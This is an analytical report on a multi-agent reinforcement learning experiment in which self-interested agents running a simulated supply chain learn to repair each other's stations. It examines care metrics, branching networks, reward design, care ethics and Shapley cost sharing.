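# Reciprocity and care among deep reinforcement learning agents in supply networks

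## A supply chain run by self-interested learning agents

The Supply Chain gridworld is a computer simulation of a small production line in which four learning programs each run one station. *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to study groups whose members share a network but earn separate incomes, such as farmers along one irrigation system. Each program earns reward only for the goods it processes at its own station. The stations break down often, and no program can repair one alone. The rules give no reward for repairing another program's station, but the programs came to do it during training.

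### Learning agents and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical reward (often zero) and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy, and the agent learns through many small changes to the network's numbers.

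Agents usually give a near reward more weight than a distant one. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Supply Chain uses γ = 0.99, so one point is worth 0.90 now if it is ten steps away and 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away. Discounting matters for repairs because any benefit comes after the work.

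*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) defines multi-agent reinforcement learning as several agents sharing one environment, each pursuing its own objective while adapting to the others. In this kind of experiment, each agent treats its neighbours as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explicitly makes the same simplification. When a neighbour starts doing repairs, such an agent observes only that stations stay broken for less time.

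A social dilemma arises when private and common interests conflict. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give three conditions: the group does better whenever a member cooperates, each member can sometimes do better for itself by not cooperating ("defecting"), and everyone prefers all cooperating to all defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In the version that Leibo and colleagues present, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who each maximize their own score both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

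Real dilemmas seldom consist of a single choice between two options. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation is a property of a whole policy, comes in degrees, and plays out over time with partial information. Supply Chain is a dilemma of this kind.

### The rules

The world is a flat grid. Units of goods enter at a source and travel along a fixed track to a sink, where they leave. Four centres (the paper's "processing centers") stand along the track, and each of the four agents owns one. In the basic layout, the track runs in a circle past centres 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn.

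- An episode, meaning one play of the game, lasts 1000 steps.
- At every step each source has a 10% chance of releasing a new unit.
- Every unit on the track moves one space per step. If another unit occupies the next space, the moving unit disappears for good.
- A unit stops beside each centre and waits until the owner stands on that centre's processing tile. The owner then earns +1 and the unit can go on.
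- Each time a centre processes a unit, it has a 25% chance of breaking. A broken centre lets nothing through.
- A repair takes two agents at once, one on the processing tile and one on a separate repair tile. It carries no reward.

One variant lets centres mend themselves after a random delay, but the basic game switches this off.

When all four centres are intact and each owner is on its processing tile, a unit moves from the source to centre 1 and stops. Agent 1 earns a point, and the unit moves on. The same happens at centres 2, 3 and 4, and the unit then leaves through the sink. The chance that it does so without breaking any centre is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so roughly two in three units that complete the route break at least one centre.

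Now suppose that a unit breaks centre 2. Agent 2 already has its point. The next unit passes centre 1, stops at centre 2 and stays there, and agent 2 can stand on the processing tile for as long as it likes without earning anything. The unit after that runs into the waiting one and disappears, and so does every later arrival. Centres 3 and 4 run dry. This goes on until one of the other three agents walks to centre 2's repair tile while agent 2 stands on the processing tile. The centre then works again, agent 2 collects a point for the unit that was waiting, and the helper walks home with nothing to show for the trip. (Repairs of this kind are what the experiment counts as "care".)

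### What a repair costs, and what no repairs cost

While the helper is away, its own centre processes nothing, and the rules allow a rough estimate of the loss. When the chain is flowing, a unit arrives every ten steps on average. One unit can wait safely beside an unattended centre, but any that arrive behind it vanish. A helper that leaves when no unit is waiting therefore loses on average about 0.09 of a unit if it returns after five steps, 0.35 after ten and 1.1 after twenty. Discounting adds slightly to the loss because a delayed point is worth less.

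An agent thus always does better to stay at its post if another agent will do the repair. If every agent leaves repairs to the others, the line stops almost at once. A centre with a 25% chance of breaking at each use handles four units on average before it fails, so centre 1 would stop working after about 40 of the 1000 steps. Fewer units get past each later centre. With no repairs, and with owners who never leave their tiles, the four agents would earn on average about 4.0, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.5 points in a whole episode, or fewer than ten points in total. One source releases about 100 units per episode, so the maximum is 400 points. No group could reach it, because handling every unit at every centre would cause about 100 breakdowns, one for every ten steps, and each would need a visitor to repair it.

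These calculations assume the stated 10% inflow rate, which cannot be right for some of the experiments. In three layouts where the track branches, Bakker and colleagues report that agent 1 earned between 119 and 136 points per episode, which exceeds what a single source could supply at that rate. Their figures for the share of units that reached a sink imply that about 200 units entered. The inflow in those layouts was evidently about double the published rate, so the rewards there should not be compared with a ceiling of 400.

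Bakker and colleagues argue from the game's rules that it is a social dilemma. The third of Willis and colleagues' conditions for one plainly holds, given the gap between ten points and anything a working line could earn. In the terms of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), repairing looks like a public goods problem, in which individuals give up something of their own to provide something the whole group uses, and each is tempted to free-ride. But Bakker and colleagues do not test the claim by playing fixed mixtures of cooperating and defecting policies against each other. Willis and colleagues ran that test on three other games, and one of them, Externality Mushrooms, failed. Its agents choose between mushrooms that feed only the eater and mushrooms that feed everyone. The design suggested a dilemma, but selfish agents also benefited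 from the generous choice, because eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow, and the group did best with one defector in it.

Supply Chain might have a similar loophole. A repair at centre 1 restores the flow of units to every agent further along the track, including the one that made the repair, so some repairs may be more of an investment than a sacrifice. Agents are still tempted to leave the work to others, since three of them gain from a repair that only one has to make.

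### What a network game would miss

Economists have long studied such situations as network games. *Compositional modelling of network games* (2020) describes a network game as one in which the players are points on a graph, some of them joined by lines, and each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its immediate neighbours. In a typical example, each player decides once whether to invest in something its neighbours can also use.

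The supply chain has an underlying graph, but the graph omits distance and time, which make up most of what an agent has to consider. Moving the centres further apart leaves the graph unchanged, but on the figures above, lengthening an absence from ten steps to twenty triples the resulting loss. Timing matters too, because a unit that arrives too early vanishes, a late repair saves less, and an agent can respond to what its neighbours did earlier. Bakker and colleagues point out on their conference poster that tit-for-tat, helping those who help you, could not arise in a network game played only once, because there is no earlier move to answer. Dependence also extends beyond a single link, since agent 4 earns nothing unless centres 1, 2 and 3 all work.

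The richer model is too complex to solve by hand, so Bakker and colleagues had to train agents in it and observe what they did.

### How the agents learned

Each agent sees the world as an image of 13 by 13 coloured pixels and can move up, down, left or right, or wait. It isn't told what a repair is, so it has to reach the right tile at the right moment by chance and then learn how that is connected to later reward.

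The agents learn by an actor-critic method. One output of the network, the actor, gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, estimates future discounted reward. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The network also contains an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. Without this kind of memory, an agent could respond only to the current image and not to the fact that a neighbour had come to help fifty steps ago.

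Bakker and colleagues trained a population of eight agents, each with its own neural network. For every episode they drew four of the eight and placed them at random centres, so an agent might own centre 1 in one episode and centre 4 in the next. In one experiment they fixed the positions. Each agent trained for a billion steps, equivalent to a million episodes, using experience from 400 copies of the game running in parallel. They repeated the training eight times from different random starts, and the runs differed considerably.

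Eight runs of one small game provide limited evidence, and Bakker and colleagues write that they do not expect their conclusions to apply generally. They present the work as a demonstration of a method. Computing time is a weaker reason for small samples now than it was in 2021. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of nine social-dilemma games rewritten for graphics processors. It does not include Supply Chain, but its simpler games ran for a billion steps in under three hours on one such processor, compared with 150 hours or more on older software.

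### Why each agent has its own reward

Giving all four agents the sum of everybody's points would encourage them to repair one another's centres, because a repair that helped the line would also help the repairer. Bakker and colleagues rejected this for two reasons, the first being the "lazy agent" problem.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two footballers learn only from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team then does worse on average whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. In the paper's grid experiments, training both agents as a single learner on the joint reward ended with one active agent and one idle one. When each agent learned separately from the team reward, it often received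 reward for something a teammate had done out of its sight and could not tell which of its own actions, if any, had mattered.

The lazy-agent problem is real, but Guo and colleagues found that agents with a common reward still earned more in total than agents with individual rewards in all nine SocialJax games. In Clean Up, where some agents have to leave the apple harvest to clean a river, the group with individual rewards earned nothing and the group with a common reward earned 970. The group did better still, averaging 1780, when each agent valued another's point half as much as its own. This result fits the lazy-agent explanation, since some individual stake seems to keep agents working, but it does not support purely individual rewards.

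Language models show the same split. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined pairs in which one agent plans and the other works out the steps, with a single reward for the final answer. The second agent drifted into copying or summarising the first, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 despite the training. The researchers traced part of this to a training formula that favoured shorter exchanges, so the shared reward was not the only cause. By contrast, in *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, without trying to identify each agent's contribution. The agents learned to divide the work and to review one another's output more often. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as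 an organisation and 23.8% alone.

However, all nine of those agents share one neural network, and Sunehag and colleagues had already found that sharing a network helps prevent laziness, because what one agent learns is available to the others. Each agent in Supply Chain has its own network. Bakker and colleagues did not try a common reward, so it is an open question whether one would have left some of these agents idle.

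The second reason, that a single shared objective does not carry over to systems that include people, is the better one. The owners along a real irrigation channel or supply chain do not pool their income. Separate rewards also make the experiment a better test, because under a common reward an agent that mends its neighbour's centre directly raises its own score. When rewards are separate, the helper can benefit only through the chain itself or through what the neighbour does next.

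## What counts as care between agents

Bakker and colleagues define "care" as an agent's completed repair of a broken centre that belongs to another agent. The definition does not depend on why the agent made the repair, how long it was away from its own post or whether the owner ever returned the favour.

### The care matrix

The repairs in an episode fit into a table, the care matrix, with a row and a column for each agent. The entry C(i,j) is the number of times agent i repaired agent j's centre, divided by the number of times any centre broke:

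C(i,j) = (repairs by agent i to agent j's centre) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄)

B₁ is the number of breakages at centre 1, and so on. In an invented episode with 40 breakages, agent 2 repaired centre 1 fourteen times, agent 1 repaired centre 2 ten times, agent 4 repaired centre 3 eight times, and agent 3 repaired centre 4 five times.

| Helper | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
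| Agent 1 | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.35 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.125 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | – |

Bakker and colleagues are inconsistent about what the rows and columns of such a table represent. Their prose describes the entries as care that an agent receives, but in their notation C(i,j) counts the repairs that agent i makes to agent j's centre. Their conference abstract has the same mismatch, and their poster mentions only care "between" two agents. The printed matrices seem to follow the prose, because the paper places early upstream care, such as agent 2 repairing centre 1, in the upper-right triangle, where the row number is smaller than the column number. The formula for care direction (whether help goes mostly towards the source or the sink) follows the notation. In this report, C(i,j) always means care that agent i gives to agent j, so the rows are the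 helpers. Readers comparing this with the paper's matrices need to swap rows and columns.

A small entry does not necessarily mean that an agent was neglected. In the example, C(3,4) is only 0.125, but agent 4 may have needed only five repairs, since few units reach centre 4. Measuring how reliably agent 4 got help would require dividing by the breakages at centre 4 alone.

The matrix shows how a group divides up its repairs, but the sum of its entries also gives little information about how many repairs the group makes, at least when centres cannot mend themselves. A broken centre processes nothing, so it can't break again until somebody repairs it, and at most four breakages can be left unrepaired when the episode ends. In the example, the group repairs 37 of 40 breakages, so the entries add up to 0.925, and the lowest possible sum is 0.9.

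The raw number of repairs shows how much the agents help, but it is almost the same thing as reward. Each processed unit has a 25% chance of breaking the centre, so an agent earns four points per breakage on average, and its breakages exceed the repairs it receives by at most one. If each repair involves the owner and one helper, the average group reward must lie between four times the average number of repairs and 16 points more than that. Bakker and colleagues report a strong correlation between group reward and total care, but these rules make one almost inevitable.

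### Help without altruism or payment

An altruistic agent counts part of another agent's reward as its own, like the agents in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiment that valued a neighbour's point at half a point. In Supply Chain, agents give each other's rewards zero weight, so "care" describes what an agent does and implies nothing about what it values.

No one pays the helper. A repair earns no points, and the owner cannot give the helper any. Bakker and colleagues contrast this with "irrigation games", in which farmers share the upkeep of a channel and can settle their shares in money. A standard solution, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, splits the cost of each stretch equally among everyone who depends on it. For four centres in a line, all four agents would pay a quarter each towards centre 1, agents 2, 3 and 4 a third each towards centre 2, agents 3 and 4 half each towards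 centre 3, and agent 4 the whole cost of centre 4. But agent 4 has no money and cannot do the repair alone, so another agent must have its own reason to help.

### When the designer builds cooperation in

A designer can also get agents to cooperate by rewarding them for it, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did in *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Resource Balancing*. Because world trade is lopsided, empty shipping containers pile up in some ports and run short in others. The researchers trained ships, each an agent, to move the empties in a simulation based on a shipping company's data. The simulation had 31 ships on four circular routes, 17 ports and 3000 containers. Whenever a ship reached a port, it chose what fraction of the available empties to load or unload.

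They compared three designs, which differ in how far a ship's "awareness" extends:

- With self awareness, the ship observes its own cargo and the port where it is. It earns a small bonus, never more than one point, for stock left in the port, and loses five points for each container the port lacks before the next ship arrives.
- With territorial awareness, the ship also observes the next port, the next ship and averages for its whole route. The published reward formula stays the same.
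- With diplomatic awareness, the ship also observes the routes that cross its own, and its reward becomes α × (its own reward) + (1 − α) × (a reward based on stocks and shortages on the crossing routes). In the main experiment α was 0.5.

| Design | Requested containers supplied, all ports | Requested containers supplied, Shekou | Empties shipped out of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 72.0% | 25% | 1318 |
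| Territorial | 83.5% | 72% | 2209 |
| Diplomatic | 96.0% | 95% | 3246 |

Without repositioning, the ports could supply only 29.9% of the containers requested, and no method could have exceeded about 99.0%. The best conventional planning method, which knew the future orders, reached 89.0%. The Chinese port of Shekou shows most clearly where the improvement came from. Singapore, the only port on Shekou's route with a surplus, didn't have enough empty containers to supply it, so the rest had to come from America, with ships on one route leaving containers in Tokyo or Kobe for ships on another to collect.

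Li and colleagues also varied α. The ships performed poorly with α = 1, when they still observed the neighbouring routes but earned nothing for helping them. They also performed poorly when only the neighbours' part of the reward counted, and performed best at α = 0.4. So information about other routes' shortages was not enough, and the designers had to make those shortages reduce the ship's reward. A ship that left containers in Tokyo for another route was then working for its own reward, as its designers intended. This makes sense for a company that owns all the ships, but it can't show whether separate owners would help one another.

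The increase from 72.0% to 83.5% is closer to what happens in Supply Chain, because the ships served the ports better with no new reward for doing so. But all the ships on a route shared one neural network, whereas each Supply Chain agent has its own.

### Tronto's ethics of care

Bakker and colleagues cite *Moral Boundaries* (1993), by the political scientist Joan Tronto, when they introduce their measure of care, but they don't discuss the book. Tronto is one of the main writers on the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's relationships and their dependence on each other. *Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), an excerpt from the book, gives a definition she devised with Berenice Fisher, in which care covers whatever people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. That world includes the body, the self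 and the environment, so people can care for objects as well as for each other.

Production is generally not care on this account, but repair can be. Tronto gives "the repair person fixing the broken thing" as an example of care. This distinction suits Supply Chain well, since processing goods is production and mending a centre is care.

Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases, and in ENS Lyon's *Care* Tronto attaches a value to each:

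- Caring about is noticing that somebody or something has a need. Its value is attentiveness.
- Taking care of is accepting responsibility for the need and working out how to meet it. Its value is responsibility.
- Care-giving is the hands-on work. Its value is competence, which Tronto regards as a moral quality and not a technical one.
- Care-receiving is the response of the person or thing cared for, which shows whether the care worked. Its value is responsiveness.

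Uhde and Tronto (2014) discuss a fifth phase that Tronto added later, "caring with", whose values are trust and solidarity.

A completed repair is care-giving and also part of care-receiving, because it only counts if the centre works again, just as a tuned piano, another of Tronto's examples, sounds good again. It doesn't show the earlier phases, attentiveness and responsibility. An agent that sets out when it sees a breakage and an agent that tours the other centres on a fixed round could end up with identical rows in the care matrix, although only the first is attentive in any sense. The matrix also doesn't show whether an agent goes because it has taken responsibility for the job or because it happened to be nearby. One could look for both phases by recording how soon a helper leaves after a breakage and how often it visits working centres, but Bakker and colleagues report neither measure.

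Tronto sets a stricter standard, mostly reserving "care" for cases where the activity and a caring disposition occur together. She describes care as starting from the other's needs. Someone who checks patients' vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it only as a job does caring work without the disposition. Supply Chain agents do, at most, caring work in this sense.

Payment matters less in Tronto's account of care than in the experiment, since she counts a nurse giving medication as a care-giver. Her worry is about treating care as a commodity. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010), she argues that this makes care look scarce, as if every hour of it had to be taken from something else. A Supply Chain agent does have to spend time away from its own centre to help at a neighbour's, though a short absence does little harm.

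According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, critics find Fisher and Tronto's definition too broad because it counts almost every human activity as care. The same entry describes a narrower definition by Diemut Bubeck, who limits care to face-to-face help with needs that people cannot possibly meet themselves. She calls help with things they could do for themselves "service". Bubeck doesn't require emotional attachment. Her definition fits the two-agent repair rule better than Tronto's does, since an owner can't mend its centre alone and the helper has to come in person.

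### Hard cases

If agent 2 repairs centre 1 only because no units are reaching its own centre, the repair still counts as care. These agents learn only from their own reward, so excluding self-interested repairs would leave almost nothing to count. Tronto would probably disagree, since the repair began with agent 2's own need, and in ordinary speech we might call it looking after one's supplier.

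Agent 2 gets units from centre 1, so it directly restores its own supply when it repairs that centre. Agent 1 gets nothing from centre 2, so if it repairs that centre regularly, it must benefit in some other way.

Failed attempts are more awkward because the care matrix doesn't record them. Suppose agent 4 walks to the repair tile of centre 3, but agent 3 is away and nobody steps onto the processing tile. Agent 4 waits, then goes home. By the earlier estimate, it loses about a third of a unit by spending ten steps away.

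Philosophers disagree about the human version of this case, as Bennett (2023) explains in *Degrees of Care*. Eva Feder Kittay treats "care" as an achievement term, like "cure". On her view, help isn't yet care in the full sense unless the recipient accepts it as care. Her example of failure is someone who means to water a plant but unknowingly gives it vinegar. Steven Steyl replies that care can fail through bad luck and still be care. Bennett would treat care as a matter of degree instead of all or nothing.

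The experiment's definition follows Kittay's in requiring uptake, which here is physical because another agent has to stand on the other tile. This definition is right for explaining how many goods get through, since a failed visit repairs nothing, but it is a poor measure of willingness to help. An agent that never leaves its post scores zero, and so does one that keeps visiting broken centres and finding nobody there. The missing owner may be away repairing a third centre, in which case one agent's help has caused another's attempt to fail. Judging whether an agent is selfish would therefore require knowing how often it visited a broken centre without success.

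The definition also counts lucky repairs. In one run, the care matrix already had some entries above zero at the end of the first stage of training, although Bakker and colleagues note that the agents had not yet learned when a repair was worth making. Some agents had presumably wandered onto the right tile at the right moment. A lucky repair gets the line moving as well as any other, but a few early in training are not evidence that an agent has learned to help.

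## Who has a reason to help upstream or downstream

Because the agents learn only from their own rewards, they are likely to keep repairing another agent's centre only if doing so earns them points. In Supply Chain, units travel one way, from source to sink, so an agent's points depend on its own centre and every centre upstream. Events downstream don't directly affect its points.

### What a repair is worth to each agent

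In a chain of four centres without repairs, the agents' average incomes of about 4.0, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.5 points all follow from one formula. The kth agent goes on earning only while centres 1 to k all survive, and the chance of that is 0.75^k for each unit, so its average income over the whole episode is

1 / (1 − 0.75^k)

The same formula gives the value of a repair. Centres don't age, so repairing the only broken one makes the chain as good as new. The table shows how many points each agent can then expect before its supply or its own centre fails again.

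| Broken centre | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 gains | Agent 3 gains | Agent 4 gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Centre 2 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Centre 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Centre 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

These figures ignore discounting, which would lower them a little. Agent 2's 2.3 points are worth about 2.0 if one unit is ready immediately and the others follow ten steps apart on average.

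Every agent gains when centre 1 works again, but only agent 4 gains directly from a repair to centre 4. Centre 3 is at nearly the same disadvantage, because agent 4 is the only other agent that gains directly from its repair.

Agent 1 also gives up more by helping than agent 2 does. When centre 1 breaks, agent 2 soon runs out of units, so it loses almost nothing by leaving its post. When centre 2 breaks, units keep arriving at centre 1, so agent 1 would lose about a third of a unit by leaving for ten steps. The social dilemma therefore lies in the downstream repairs, apart from the temptation to let another agent repair centre 1.

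Agent 1 can still profit from repairing centre 2, but only if agent 2 then repairs centre 1. Agent 2 gains nothing from that repair until centre 2 works, but can then expect 2.3 points from it, while agent 1 can expect 4. This gives agent 1 a reason to repair centre 2, which is how Bakker and colleagues explain the downstream repairs in their experiment.

The argument is even stronger for agents 3 and 4. If agent 3 leaves centre 4 broken, no other agent has a direct reason to mend centre 3. But agent 1 has little reason to visit centre 4, because agents 2 and 3 have a reason to keep centre 1 working anyway. This fits the training run Bakker and colleagues describe in most detail, in which agents 1 and 2 ended up repairing each other's centres, as did agents 3 and 4.

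### If surplus units could queue

All of this depends on the rule that a unit disappears when the space ahead of it is occupied. Production engineers usually model lines differently. In *Modeling for Non-exponential Production Systems Using Parts Flow Data* (2024), goods can wait in a storage space, or buffer, between machines. A working machine is "starved" when the machine before it is down and the buffer between them is empty. It is "blocked" when the machine after it is down and the buffer between them is full. The first machine is never starved, and the last is never blocked.

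In Supply Chain, a breakdown can starve centres downstream but cannot block centres upstream, because units vanish instead of queuing. If units queued, a breakdown at centre 2 would eventually back up to centre 1 and stop agent 1 from earning, which would give agent 1 a direct reason to repair downstream. This is an inference from the rules, and Bakker and colleagues did not try such a variant.

Small buffers should encourage downstream help more than large ones, because they would fill sooner. With one unit arriving every ten steps, a buffer with room for ten would take about 100 steps to fill, and at the experiment's discount rate a point lost 100 steps from now counts for only 0.37 of a point lost now. Agents would also lose less by helping if there were queues, because their own units would wait for them to come back.

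### Care direction

Bakker and colleagues summarise which way help flows in a single number, the care direction D:

D = Σ s(i,j) × C(i,j) / Σ C(i,j)

Both sums run over all pairs of agents. C(i,j) is the entry in the care matrix for repairs by agent i to agent j's centre. The sign s(i,j) is 1 if centre j lies upstream of centre i, −1 if it lies downstream, and 0 if neither, as when the centres are on separate branches. D is 1 when all help goes upstream and −1 when all goes downstream.

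In the invented episode with 40 breakages, agents 2 and 4 made 22 upstream repairs between them, and agents 1 and 3 made 15 downstream. The number of breakages cancels out, so

D = (22 − 15) / 37 = 0.19

In a chain, D would be 1 if agents responded only to the direct gains in the table above. A lower value means some help went to agents who could not return it through the flow of units. In a chain, the downstream share of all repairs is (1 − D)/2, or 41% in this example.

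D does not show who helped whom. If agent 2 repairs centres 1 and 3 equally often and no other agent does anything, D is 0 even though no agent reciprocates. Care reciprocity, a separate measure, would show this. In a branched network, a D near 0 can also mean that agents mostly repaired centres on other branches.

Longer trips should discourage downstream help more than upstream help, because only the downstream helper leaves a running supply behind, so D should rise with distance. Bakker and colleagues arranged the four centres in a straight line and varied the distance between neighbours from 2 to 20 tiles. Group reward fell as the distance grew, but D did not change significantly. Agents far from their neighbours may keep making the longer trip because they cannot risk losing their only helper. Help did turn mostly upstream, however, when centres could mend themselves.

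### Three branching networks

In a chain, every agent downstream of a centre depends on it. Branches break that pattern, and Bakker and colleagues used three of them to see what happens when some agents have nobody who depends on them. Each network has four centres:

- Early fork: the track splits after centre 1. One branch leads to centre 2 and a sink, and the other leads to centre 3, centre 4 and a sink. Each branch gets half the units at random.
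- Late fork: the track runs through centres 1 and 2 and then splits, with centre 3 on one branch and centre 4 on the other.
- Split and rejoin: the track splits after centre 1, with centre 2 on one branch and centre 3 on the other, and the branches meet again before centre 4.

The results are averages over eight training runs. Efficiency is the share of entering units that reached a sink. Bakker and colleagues do not define the ± ranges.

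| Network | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Group reward | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fork | 125.9 ± 2.1 | 4.01 ± 0.48 | 55.82 ± 0.85 | 48.5 ± 2.4 | 234.2 ± 3.5 | 26.1% ± 2.1% |
| Late fork | 135.7 ± 1.3 | 116.7 ± 3.3 | 9.5 ± 4.8 | 7.5 ± 6.2 | 269.4 ± 5.1 | 8.5% ± 0.3% |
| Split and rejoin | 119.4 ± 5.1 | 31 ± 15 | 31 ± 14 | 17 ± 14 | 198 ± 21 | 8.4% ± 6.2% |

Agent 1 does best everywhere because all the others need its centre. The remaining rewards depend on the shape of the network.

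In the early fork, agent 2 earns 4.01 points, almost exactly what a centre earns with a steady supply and no repairs. No agent depends on centre 2. Agent 1 could in principle repair it in return for agent 2's help, but agents 3 and 4 also need centre 1. Agent 4 repairs centre 3 to get units, and agent 3 repairs centre 4 so that agent 4 keeps coming to centre 3. Agent 1 can therefore neglect agent 2 without losing anything.

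The neglect hurts the group. Of the roughly 63 units per episode that went down agent 2's branch, about 59 were lost there. On the other branch, agent 3 processed nearly nine out of ten of the units sent to it.

Agent 2's low score does not show that it was unhelpful. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) study asymmetric social dilemmas, in which agents get different rewards in the same situation. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays loyal, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three, so anyone comparing only the sentences would mistake the betrayer for the victim. Demir and colleagues found that training methods that push agents towards equal rewards can encourage defection in such games. Supply Chain, if it is a social dilemma at all, is an asymmetric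 one, since the four agents' scores range from 1.5 to 4.0 points even when they all refuse to help.

In the late fork, nobody depends on centre 3 or centre 4, and agents 3 and 4 earned little. Once their centres have failed, they have no stake in the centres upstream either, which leaves agents 1 and 2 to repair each other. Agents 3 and 4 did earn more than the 4 points that an unrepaired centre would bring, so somebody must have helped them occasionally. The ranges in the table show that their two rewards varied a good deal from run to run, but the share of units reaching a sink, which depends on the sum of those rewards, hardly varied. This may be because one of the two agents got the occasional help in some runs and the other got it in the rest.

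In the split-and-rejoin network, agents 2 and 3 each need centre 1. Agent 4 also needs centre 1, but it needs only one of centres 2 and 3, so it has a weaker interest in either. No other agent needs centre 4. Averaged over the runs, agents 2 and 3 gave the most help to agent 1, which returned some of it. Agent 4 exchanged some repairs with agents 2 and 3 but earned the least.

Group reward is a poor guide to how well the whole system works. The late fork had the highest group reward, but over 90% of its units never reached a sink. A unit that passes centres 1 and 2 earns two points even if it disappears straight afterwards. The early fork had a lower group reward but three times the efficiency.

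Route length explains part of the difference in group reward. A unit can earn three points in the late fork, but only two on agent 2's branch of the early fork. The efficiency figures allow a rough correction. In the early fork, agents 2 and 4 sent 52.5 units, or 26.1% of the total, to the sinks, so about 201 units entered. The other two networks took in about as many. With 200 units, the highest possible group reward is about 500 points in the early fork and 600 in each of the others. The early fork's group therefore earned 47% of what was possible, slightly ahead of the other groups, which earned 45% and 33%.

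### Eight runs, several outcomes

In the network that splits and rejoins, the runs differed widely, which the averages don't show. Bakker and colleagues printed the care matrices of all eight runs and found that training had settled into several distinct, stable patterns. In five runs, agents repaired each other as they did in the other networks, though not always in the same pairs. Agent 1 exchanged repairs with both agent 2 and agent 3 in one of these runs, and with only one of them in the other four.

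Agent 1 could pair with either agent 2 or agent 3, because the two are in equivalent positions and it needs only one reliable helper. If it pairs with agent 2, centre 3 can stay broken, and agent 3 then has no reason to repair anything. Few runs may therefore have come close to the average of 31 points for each middle agent. If the favoured one earned about 56 points, like agent 3 in the early fork, and the neglected one about 4, each would average about 30 across many runs. This is a guess, since Bakker and colleagues did not publish the rewards for individual runs.

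The agents change places between episodes, so a lasting pair at centres 1 and 2 requires all of them to learn that owners in those positions repair each other's centres. The pairing is therefore closer to a convention than to a bond between two particular agents.

### How irrigators would divide the upkeep

The Shapley rule for irrigation channels predicts a different pattern of help. It comes from a general method for dividing joint costs, in which each user pays the extra cost it causes when users join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Centre 3, for example, becomes necessary when either agent 3 or agent 4 first joins. Each is equally likely to join before the other, so each pays half of the centre's cost. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that for costs of this kind the method reduces to a simple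 rule already proposed for airport landing charges.

Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, apply the same equal split to channels with branches. If each of four centres in a chain costs 1 to maintain, the agents' total shares are:

- Agent 1: 1/4 = 0.25
- Agent 2: 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58
- Agent 3: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.08
- Agent 4: 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.08

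Apart from what agents pay towards their own centres, all the money goes upstream, so D would be exactly 1. According to Márkus and colleagues, one of the rule's defining properties is that a user's payment doesn't depend on the cost of sections it doesn't use. Agent 1 in the experiment violates this property whenever it repairs centre 2.

Bakker and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumption that users can pay one another. The two-agent repair rule also matters, because agent 4 needs a visitor to repair its centre and can offer only upstream work in return. The Shapley rule also assumes that users will pay their shares, but nothing obliges agents 2, 3 and 4 to repair centre 1. They have no reason to repair it once their own centres fail, so agent 1 has to keep at least one of those centres working.

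In the early fork, the four agents would pay 0.25, 1.25, 0.75 and 1.75 under the Shapley rule. Agent 2 would cover the full upkeep of its own centre and a quarter of centre 1's, and it would stay in business. In the experiment, however, its centre broke after about four units and stayed broken. This form of the rule does not apply to the network that rejoins, because Márkus and colleagues require exactly one path from the source to each user.

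Real irrigators often depart from the Shapley rule too. Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, argue that people who share a resource frequently make and enforce their own rules without an outside authority. Aadland and Kolpin (2001), in *Environmental Determinants of Cost Sharing*, surveyed ranchers on 94 shared ditches in two Montana counties, where such arrangements had often lasted more than a century. On 27 ditches, users paid nothing for repairs downstream of their land. They either divided costs much as the Shapley rule does or looked after their own stretches. On the other 67, everyone shared the cost of all repairs, so ranchers near the stream helped pay for work at the far end. If the four supply-chain agents divided the cost of every repair equally, D would be 0.

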